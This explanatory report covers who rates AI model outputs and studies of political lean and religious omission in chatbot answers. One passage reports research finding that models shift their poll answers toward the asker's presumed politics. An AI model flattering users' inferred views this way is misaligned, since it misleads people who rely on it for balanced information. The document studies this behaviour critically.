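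These raters were demographically quite different from AI developers. About half were women and hardly any had a doctorate, whereas most AI researchers are men with doctorates. The raters were still far more educated than the public. In another Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 66% of the 324 US crowdworkers had a degree, compared with 33% of Americans.

None of the tables covers politics or religion, although Anthropic asked its raters about sexual orientation and disability, and DeepMind asked about sexual orientation and household income. The omission may be innocent, since Anthropic took categories for its red-teaming survey from the US census, which doesn't ask about politics or religion. Still, nobody can tell from these tables whether the raters had similar politics.

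OpenAI's percentages also describe very few people. The 22% who were Filipino and the 22% who were Bangladeshi were four people each, and the 17% who were American were three. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that 53% of the raters were in Southeast Asia, but that is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. OpenAI's table has no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshis may have chosen Southeast Asian as the nearest option. Most people in the Philippines and Bangladesh are religious, so the raters may well have been more religious than OpenAI's staff.

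Rater pools differ from project to project. The raters OpenAI used for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) were more likely to be white and American than those it used two years later. Google published demographic tables for its chatbot's crowdworkers in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) and acknowledged that these workers might not reflect the chatbot's users.

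These tables count each person once, but some raters do far more work than others. At one point, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues had collected. In the red-teaming project, about 50 of some 300 workers wrote 80% of the attacks. Groups this small can leave out a minority view by chance. If 5% of potential recruits hold a view, a random group of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody who holds it.

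The companies also tuned their models strongly towards these few people's preferences, though neither trained to the theoretical limit. OpenAI set the penalty strength b at 0.02, well below the lowest value in the worked example. Anthropic set it at 0.001, which Bai and colleagues thought might be too weak to matter.

### How companies chose their raters

OpenAI screened applicants in four ways. Applicants flagged sensitive text, which included political and judgmental content, and ranked model answers. The researchers measured how closely the flags and rankings matched their own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored out of seven. Finally, they said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge, a question OpenAI added because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

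The 75% agreement threshold applied to both the flags and the rankings, though Ouyang and colleagues treated it as a soft cutoff and made the final choice subjectively. The standard was demanding, since researchers in OpenAI's earlier summarization project agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

A test like this can filter applicants by worldview even if nobody intends it to. Suppose 90 of 100 test items concern plain quality and ten concern contested values, and two applicants each match the researchers on 72 of the plain items. The one who shares the researchers' values scores 82 and passes, while the one who disagrees on all ten contested items scores 72 and probably fails. A third applicant who matched the researchers on 80 plain items would pass whatever her values. The filter therefore affects mainly borderline applicants, and its strength depends on how many contested items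 the test contains.

OpenAI's data suggest that screening made little difference to ratings of answers to ordinary requests. The company hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without testing them, and this group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as strongly as the screened raters did. The unscreened raters also agreed with one another slightly more often (77% against 73%), though one would expect them to agree less often if the tests had picked unusually like-minded people.

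However, this comparison would probably not have detected a shared view on abortion. Only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, and about 8% asked for opinionated content. To save money, OpenAI had one contractor judge most comparisons of model answers. On a rarely asked moral question, the reward model may have learned from one or two people.

Anthropic chose its select workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not screen them for agreement with its researchers. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because training on many people's choices averages out individual errors.

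Developers also narrowed the pool by nationality to control quality. Anthropic tried international workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but judged their work considerably worse from spot-checks rather than a systematic study. It then invited only US-based workers on that platform. DeepMind restricted its pool to native English speakers with degrees, trained them on examples written by the researchers, and discarded the data of anyone who passed fewer than 75% of its comprehension checks.

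DeepMind's staff had more influence through the questions they asked raters. One of Sparrow's rules forbade "microaggressions", which they defined as subtle expressions of bias against historically marginalized groups. Many people, especially conservatives, reject that concept, but a rater who rejected it still had to apply it. Raters also tended to disagree about whether an answer broke the rule. Another rule forbade the model from claiming opinions or religious beliefs. Under that rule, a devout rater and an atheist should both have marked down an answer about God that professed faith. With instructions this specific, recruiting a more varied pool of raters would change little.

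### Specialists, users and AI raters

*Decoding Alignment* found no further information about OpenAI's raters for GPT-4 and later work. Anthropic included a section on crowd workers in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and has kept one since. The section is less than a page long in the 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.

*Provision record*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, quotes the passage about these workers from the card for Claude Opus 4.8. In it, Anthropic says it finds workers through "data work platforms" to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. It promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and are committed to safe working conditions, which may reassure readers worried about exploitation. The quoted passage does not give the number of workers, their countries or education,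 or how the platforms select them, so readers cannot tell from it whose values the ratings reflect.

By 2022, companies had begun to shift from open crowds to more specialized raters. OpenAI kept its team small so that researchers could talk regularly with its full-time contractors. Anthropic hired some raters by the hour and collected writing samples and evaluations from professional writers. Crowdworkers' mistakes gave companies a reason to use even more specialized raters. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to check many facts, and found that the raters often preferred answers containing broken web links. A rater without medical training is even less likely to notice a wrong dosage than a broken link.

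Hiring pharmacists to check dosages makes the pool of raters less varied in education, but this probably matters little, because their politics have little bearing on the correct dose. It would matter more if a company also asked them to rate answers about assisted dying. Staff decide which questions call for specialists, so relying on specialists gives staff more control over which raters' opinions count on questions of value.

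Ordinary users also rate answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) says the people giving OpenAI feedback had become much more diverse, because users in 193 countries could now give it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists feedback from thumbs buttons among the data Anthropic may collect. Users don't have to pass an agreement test or follow instructions for raters, so staff have less control over their individual judgments. But people who click a thumbs button are not a random sample even of users, and staff still decide how much weight to give their clicks.

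The larger change is the use of AI models as raters. Coyne reports that in early studies, training on an AI model's rankings worked about as well as training on people's, or better, and cost much less. He also points out that the principles in a constitution are usually more specific than instructions to human raters, such as "avoid harmfulness", and so contain more of the designers' preferences.

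When an AI model rates answers, staff gain influence over every question their principles clearly answer. Human raters can misunderstand or resist instructions, and their individual quirks partly cancel out. An AI rater interprets the principles in much the same way in every comparison, so its mistakes in interpretation do not average out. Where the principles are vague, the ratings depend on the rating model's own training, which may have included human ratings. Past raters may therefore still have some influence after a company stops using human raters.

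When a system relies on AI raters, readers learn little from demographic tables. They would learn more from knowing who wrote the principles, which model applied them, and how often its ratings agreed with those of people from different backgrounds.

### Three roles for raters

Whether a homogeneous rater pool is a fault depends on why a company asks raters for their judgment. Coyne distinguishes three roles: raters can extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of a public.

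OpenAI's raters played the role called extension, in which raters imitate the designers' judgments. In this role, designers should hire people who agree with them and can overrule any rating they think is wrong. Coyne therefore thinks it is misplaced to complain that these raters are unrepresentative. This makes sense for matters of style, such as whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral. If the designers' own values are too narrow, hiring different raters to imitate them will not help.

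Raters who provide evidence tell the designers something they do not already know. If it is a fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, the raters need expertise. They also need to make different mistakes. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 raters will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if all 101 make the same mistakes, their majority will be right only 60% of the time, so homogeneity removes the benefit of asking more people. Coyne adds that people may notice some harms only if they are in a position to suffer them, so a varied pool may catch more.

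Raters can also provide evidence about what a community believes, for example whether most people would find a joke offensive. In that case the pool should usually be representative, and developers should record the share of raters on each side, not just the majority verdict. A homogeneous group could still provide good evidence if its members were good at predicting other people's opinions. How much an unrepresentative pool distorts this evidence depends on how much raters' backgrounds affect their ratings, which is an empirical question.

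The third role, authority, gives raters a say because of who they are. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions give the company a reason to act even when its staff disagree. The group's right to decide comes from resembling the public, so homogeneity is a fault here even if it doesn't change any answers. An individual crowdworker has no such authority, and the company must also agree to accept the group's decisions.

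Coyne recommends this arrangement for political controversies. His example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks the choice between answering and refusing should be made with democratic input. Someone who cares more about accuracy could object that a representative group might vote to withhold a well-established fact.

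None of the three rater pools from 2022 had this kind of authority. OpenAI screened for agreement with its staff, Anthropic favored skilled conversationalists, and DeepMind excluded everyone without a degree. Each company was trying to make a model work better, and OpenAI said whose preferences it was following. But a company would mislead people if it advertised the diversity of such a pool as public input. Coyne warns that this can shift responsibility for a model's behavior onto raters, even though the designers still control that behavior.

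Companies can also undermine their own aims by mixing the roles. OpenAI looked for raters who could recognize what offends different groups, which calls for independent judgment, but it marked applicants down for disagreeing with its researchers. In its instructions, the company asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers and explained these terms at length, but Coyne argues that a rater still could not tell whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or her own. If raters resolved that doubt differently, some of their disagreement came from how they understood the job rather than from their values.

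When an AI model does the rating, Coyne's question about roles applies to the people who write the principles. The model mainly applies the judgment of whoever writes them, whether staff or a representative group of the public. If staff write them, the variety of views among those few people matters more than the variety among thousands of crowdworkers.

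## Political views in model answers compared with the public's

Staff, raters and written principles affect users only through the finished model's answers. Researchers have compared those answers with public opinion mainly on politics, usually by giving a model questions from an opinion poll.

### Scoring a model against a population

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed the method that many later studies borrow. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a series of US polls by the Pew Research Center. Pew records its respondents' politics, age, income and religion, so the team knew how the whole sample and each of 60 groups within it had answered each question.

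A model that answers once gives only one answer, but it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The team read off the probabilities of the letters that stood for the answer options, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They then measured the 1-Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the public's. This is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one option costs 1. The order of the options counts, so "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. The score for a question is

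score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical, and the team averaged the scores over all questions.

Suppose a poll asks how much the government should do about a problem. Of the public, 50% answer "a great deal", 30% "some" and 20% "nothing". A model's probabilities are 80%, 20% and 0%. To turn the model's answers into the public's, one has to move 30 points from "a great deal" to "some", and 20 points from "some" to "nothing". That is 50 points moved by one step, a distance of 0.5, and the score is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Other models would score as follows:

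| Model's answers (a great deal / some / nothing) | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% / 20% / 0% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 1.3 | 0.35 |

A model that always answers "a great deal" and one that always answers "some" get the same score, because the score doesn't show the direction in which a model differs from the public. Researchers have to compare a model's scores for different groups to find a lean. Uniform answers also lower the score. A model that always gives the public's most common answer scores only 0.65, less than the model that sometimes says "some". Strong preference tuning makes answers more uniform, so a tuned model can score badly without favoring an unusual opinion.

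### OpinionQA's results in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer in its answers to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models' answers were about as far from the public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change were from each other.

The base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The scores for an OpenAI base model, davinci, and a later tuned model, text-davinci-003, show the pattern by political outlook:

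| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model was further than the base model from every group, including liberals. It counted as liberal because its distance from liberals had grown the least. Much of this distance came from how uniform its answers were. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. It approved of Joe Biden 99% of the time, while real Democrats were more divided. When the researchers compared it with each group's most common answer instead, it matched liberals and moderates well, so it tended to give the typical liberal answer without reflecting the disagreement among liberals.

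The two models may have differed in more than their tuning. AI21's tuned model kept roughly the same profile as its base models. The lean also varied by topic, with OpenAI's tuned models closer to conservatives on religion.

All nine models poorly represented the opinions of some groups, including people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rater pool included almost nobody over 65. They do not conclude that the raters caused the gap, because information about the raters for OpenAI's commercial models was not public. Their results also give reason to doubt that explanation, since the base models represented these groups poorly too, and no rater had worked on those models.

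Later in 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the comparison across countries using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. By default, their model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and in some European and South American countries. When they asked the model to take a country's perspective, its answers moved closer to opinion there but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of its speakers.

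### The same questions with newer models

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) used the same distance measure on six newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of 1,540 questions from the same Pew panel, it calculated whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. A model with no lean would be closer to Democrats on about half the questions. The six models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

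On the 500 most partisan questions, the six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time by default. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to 14–43%, so all six ended up closer to Republicans. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat had a smaller effect, raising the share to 85–93%.

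Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models assume by default that the asker is on the left. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. On 30 of the most partisan questions, they predicted 75% of the time that the asker wanted the Democratic answer. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, part of the measured lean comes from the models fitting their answers to the asker's presumed views.

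Introducing the asker as an academic left the results almost unchanged, which could mean either that the models had assumed an academic from the start or that they ignored the description. The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is also ambiguous, and a model may have taken it as an instruction to answer like a Republican. The experiment more firmly supports the weaker conclusion that a model's position on a questionnaire depends on the surrounding conversation.

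In ordinary use, information about the user seems to affect answers far less. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton test in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the election just before the November midterms. With ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on, answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's party than with it off. Overall, memory changed the slant of answers by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. These users had not stated their party before asking their questions, and ChatGPT may have had little information about their politics.

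### Slant as readers perceive it

Testing models with poll questions is limited because few people use a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead had models write answers to 30 political questions and asked Americans to judge them. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared anonymized answers from 24 models in pairs, making 180,126 evaluations.

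*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's models, which were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second-strongest perceived slant, although xAI advertises them as unbiased.

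These results are hard to dismiss as Republican complaints because Democrats also perceived a left-wing slant, which they have little reason to invent. But an answer can seem slanted and still match majority opinion, as it would if it gave only the case for a policy that 70% of Americans support. Readers may also mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, as Hall acknowledges. The team tried to limit that problem by choosing questions that depend on values, such as whether to keep the death penalty.

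The slant was also easy to reduce. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and better, and said they would be more willing to use the model. The slant may still affect millions of people who don't add such an instruction.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. Both tests measure whether the model treats political views fairly, as the company defines fairness, and neither compares the model's answers with the public's views.

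OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions that staff wrote on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, on five faults: giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

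OpenAI found that charged liberal questions made its models' answers less objective than charged conservative ones did, measuring objectivity as distance from a neutral answer. Törnberg and Schimmel instead measured movement from each model's usual answer, and found that models moved much further for a Republican than for a Democrat. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model that usually answers a little left of neutral could produce both.

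OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results from paired prompts, such as requests for a persuasive essay supporting each party's health policy. Anthropic still used these prompts for Mythos 5.1.

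| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The grader was a Claude model, but it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude also had the advantage of a system prompt that told it to be balanced. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, though Gemini still scored highest.

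A model that wrote equally good essays for both parties would pass this test even if it always chose the same party when asked for its own opinion. Anthropic's high scores are therefore compatible with a political lean in the poll-style results.

### One-sided answers and the effect of a word limit

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested newer models with the questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Conservatives' complaints that chatbots were biased, and an executive order demanding neutral ones, had made the subject a partisan dispute.

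OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-leaning ones more often. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, also gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support.

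The Post had told every model to use no more than 30 words, and it is hard to present two sides of an argument in 30 words. A LessWrong article, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, reports a replication that removed the restrictions one after another. These are the shares of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
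| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions on which fewer than 30% of either party held the position assigned to it. One such question was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Post had in effect counted a model as leaning left if it didn't argue for conquest, though few Republicans would argue for it either. Removing these questions seems reasonable for a test of partisan lean, though the 30% threshold is a judgment call.

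Even an instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to make answers more one-sided, perhaps because essays usually argue for something, though this effect was within the margin of error. The change from 80% to 34% for GPT-5.5 was large, and none of the instructions that caused it mentioned politics.

The lean persisted in the replication. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored the answers to the remaining questions on how they treated each side. GPT-5.5 failed to present right-leaning arguments seriously in 21.1% of answers, but it showed at least a slight preference for left-leaning ones in 72.6%. Judged as a whole, 67.4% of its answers were left of center and 10.5% were solidly left. Claude Opus 4.8 was even-handed in 81.1% of its answers and center-left in 15.8%.

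Tests that only count which sides appear would therefore miss most of GPT-5.5's lean. A reader commenting on the article made the same point with the extreme case of a model that always gives both sides and always recommends the left-wing policy. But the finer scores are less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's human labels on 178 of 180 answers, but those labels recorded only which sides appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic models did the rescoring, and if they share the lean of the models they judged, they may have classified some left-of-center answers as balanced.

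### Forced choices and refusals

A model that presents both sides can still pick one when instructed to. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

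OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Results from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project support that objection. In the final days of the same campaign, only 2 of 576 answers to its requests for voting advice gave an outright recommendation. A user would have to insist on an answer before seeing the preference that Convovo found.

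The 97% figure does not mean that the preference is strong, because forced choices show the direction of a preference but are a poor measure of its strength. A model that only slightly favors the Democrat in every race, and always gives its most probable answer, would choose the Democrat 100% of the time. The local electorate did seem to make some difference. In heavily Republican districts, GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 races, or 85%.

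The same problem affects the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that many early studies used. It offers four degrees of agreement and no way to decline. Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models gave substantively different answers when they could write freely. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) cite that result in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* as a reason to separate whether a model takes a position from which position it takes. They let ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model respond in their own words to 105 statements, and concluded that the models often avoided taking a position rather than showing a bias. Both models are now old, and companies have changed their policies on political questions several times since.

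How researchers handle refusals can change the result. Santurkar and colleagues removed the refusal option before calculating their scores, which mattered little because their models refused as rarely as 1–2% of the time. It would matter a great deal for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused to vote on Swiss referendums 98% of the time in the main version of the test in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026). Barmettler left Gemini out of the analysis, so his averages describe only models that would vote.

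Small changes in wording also affect models' answers, especially those of base models. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes earlier work in which base models' answers varied so much with phrasing that surveys could not measure their bias. The evidence for finished assistants is more mixed. Barmettler cites a 2026 study in which the choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variation in results and phrasing for under 2%. If that result holds, a questionnaire may rank models reliably even when it places all of them too far left.

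### Where the center is

In his own experiment, Barmettler compared models' general political opinions with their decisions on particular laws. He first gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 were left of the parliament's center, and they generally agreed most with the left-wing parties. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums. The eight he could analyze mostly agreed best with the centrist and center-right parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

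Two of the models mostly voted against change. Grok 4.20 voted yes in 3 of the 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often. Such a model would look right-wing on a test with more progressive than conservative proposals.

GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome in 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler interprets results like this as centrism, but the model may have been reproducing results from its training data. Most of the referendums took place years before the experiment, and their results were public. GPT-5.4 also matched the outcome in 92.3% of the referendums in which the winning side got at most 55% of the vote. A typical Swiss voter would have been on the winning side of those referendums only slightly more than half the time.

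Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology had six models write just over 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models mostly ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and did not favor any one party. Grok was the exception, particularly on migration, crime and gender. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts.

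A position near the center in Sweden may be well to the left in the United States, where public health insurance for everyone is a partisan demand. The Swedish and American findings can therefore both be correct. A company that sells one model worldwide cannot place it at the center of every country's politics, so anyone who says a model "leans left" needs to name the public they are comparing it with.

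### The size of the lean

Most leading models still lean left of the US public, but the size of the lean depends on the task. In the 2026 tests, their answers to poll questions were closer to Democrats' about 60% of the time, and nearly 80% of the time where the parties differed most. When users ask ordinary questions and the model can answer at length, the lean appears mainly as a mild preference in answers that present both sides. This preference was common in GPT-5.5 and uncommon in Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and Anthropic's scores for even-handedness have risen, but a model's opinions can still lean to one side even if it scores high on that test.

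Grok is the main exception, and its position has changed or depends heavily on the test. In 2025, readers perceived xAI's models as among the most left-leaning. In June 2026, the Post found that Grok gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers, but by October Grok 4.7 was choosing Republicans.

The evidence that models resemble educated liberals in particular is older and more limited. It comes mainly from the 2023 OpinionQA scores, which broke the public down by education and income. Newer tests mostly compare parties, and a model close to the average Democrat may not be close to a Democrat with a doctorate. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) also found that ChatGPT's values differed from those of the average American, but this doesn't show whose values they matched.

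None of these researchers asked the people who built the models the same questions, so their results don't show whether the models' answers resemble the developers' views. A resemblance is plausible, because the available surveys found a larger share of liberals among AI practitioners and alignment researchers than among the public. But nearly all the results from 2025 and 2026 describe finished assistants, which combine the effects of web text, raters, specifications and system prompts.

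## Religion in model answers

Political tests mostly measure which side a model takes. On religion, a model can also favor one worldview by leaving another out, for example by advising a widow to see a therapist without mentioning her priest. In May 2026, researchers from four American universities published a study that measured such omissions and tested how models advise people thinking of changing their religion.

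The universities have a stake in the results. Brigham Young University (BYU), which led the work, is affiliated with the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, Baylor is Baptist, Notre Dame is Catholic and Yeshiva is Jewish. America Magazine (2026) reported that the group presented its findings alongside a speech by one of the Latter-day Saints' twelve apostles. But the researchers published their survey wording, scoring instructions and sources of questions, so outsiders can see where the design favors a large result.

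### How often models mention religion

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage, addiction and honesty. The questions, such as whether it is okay for friends to lie to each other, did not mention religion. Each model answered each question once, without a system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 (no religious content) to 4 (predominantly religious), and the team then reduced the scores to yes or no. Any reference to a religious idea, practice or leader was supposed to count, even the word "rabbi" in a list of people to talk to.

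On average, only 8.4% of answers met this low standard. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,125 US adults. Each person rated ten questions, making 11,250 ratings, on how likely an answer was to refer to religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) and Deseret News (2026) reported these results by theme:

| Type of question | Americans who expected religion | Model answers that mentioned it |
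|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

The figures for existential questions come from Deseret News. Its 3% is below the 5–16% range Axios gives for all topics, so the two outlets may have grouped the questions differently.

Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion more as a philosophical matter than as a help in daily life, because the models mention it more often when asked about death or truth than about grief or marriage. The figures in the table suggest the opposite, and one part of the paper's results also puts grief among the themes with the most mentions. The grief theme contains only ten questions, so one or two of them could change its score considerably. The low overall rate of mentions is much better established than any pattern across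 themes.

Most of the models mentioned religion in close to 10% of their answers, whether they came from American, Chinese or French companies. Grok 4.20 mentioned it noticeably more often. Wingate and colleagues suggest that Grok may have learned this from posts on the social network X, where people often argue about religion, but they did not test the idea.

The automatic scoring may have missed some mentions of religion. In one published example, GPT-5.4 suggested that a user who regretted past mistakes talk to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The researchers present this answer as having no religious content, although their scoring instructions award a point for a passing mention in a list. If Gemini often overlooked phrases like this, the true rate is higher than 8.4%.

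### How the choice of questions widened the gap

The 150 questions are not a sample of what people ask chatbots. Wingate and colleagues began with about 1.2 million possible questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They told an AI model to keep only those for which religion would very likely be an important or natural part of a strong answer, which left roughly 4,500, and further filtering reduced these to 205. The team then added 138 questions from religious and academic partners, including 60 from Latter-day Saint materials, for a total of 343.

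The researchers then kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers, which guarantees a larger average gap than in the full set. If the gaps for the 343 questions had been spread evenly between 0 and 60 percentage points, the average would have been 30 points, but the 150 largest would have averaged about 47. Chance can also inflate the gap, because each question received only about 33 ratings. A question's score could easily be ten points too high by luck, which would make the question more likely to be chosen.

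A gap probably remains without this selection. Across all 343 questions, people's expectations that religion would be mentioned averaged around 3 on a five-point scale, meaning "maybe", while models generally didn't mention it. The correlation between people's expectations and models' mentions was 0.257, so expectations accounted for only about 7% of the variation in mentions. The correlation is weak partly because a model that almost never mentions religion can't track expectations closely.

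The survey asked what people would expect to hear in a "conversation between two ordinary people", which is slightly different from what they want from a chatbot. Someone might expect a neighbor to mention God and still prefer that a chatbot didn't. For the question "How old is the universe?", the expectation score was 0.65 out of 1, and no model mentioned religion. Many respondents may have expected religion to come up but still considered 13.8 billion years a complete answer.

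More religious respondents expected more religious content, but nonreligious people also gave moderate ratings, so the expectation isn't confined to believers who want to hear their own views. Wingate and colleagues think the omission is more likely an unplanned result of training that favors secular, therapeutic or procedural advice than a sign of hostility to religion.

### Advice on changing religion

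*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) studied what models say when the user raises religion first. A simulated user told 20 models that he had belonged to one religion all his life and felt drawn to another, and asked for their thoughts. The researchers tested every move between 14 categories, which included Catholics, two kinds of Protestant, Sunni and Shiite Muslims, atheists and agnostics. This gave 182 moves and 3,640 answers.

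GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). In a check on 28 answers, its ratings were within one point of the human consensus 88% of the time. The six human raters came from the research group, and neither they nor GPT-5.4 were blind to the aim of detecting bias, so both sets of ratings may be skewed toward finding it.

For each religion, the researchers averaged a model's scores for joining it and for leaving it. The model's asymmetry is the average size of the difference between the two, ignoring the sign:

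asymmetry = average of |joining score − leaving score| over all religions

A model that encourages every move equally has an asymmetry of zero, and so does one that discourages every move equally. For example, suppose there are only three religions. A model gives a score of 5 to each move into A, 4 to a move from A to B, 3 to a move from A to C, and 4 to moves between B and C:

| Religion | Joining | Leaving | Difference |
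|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
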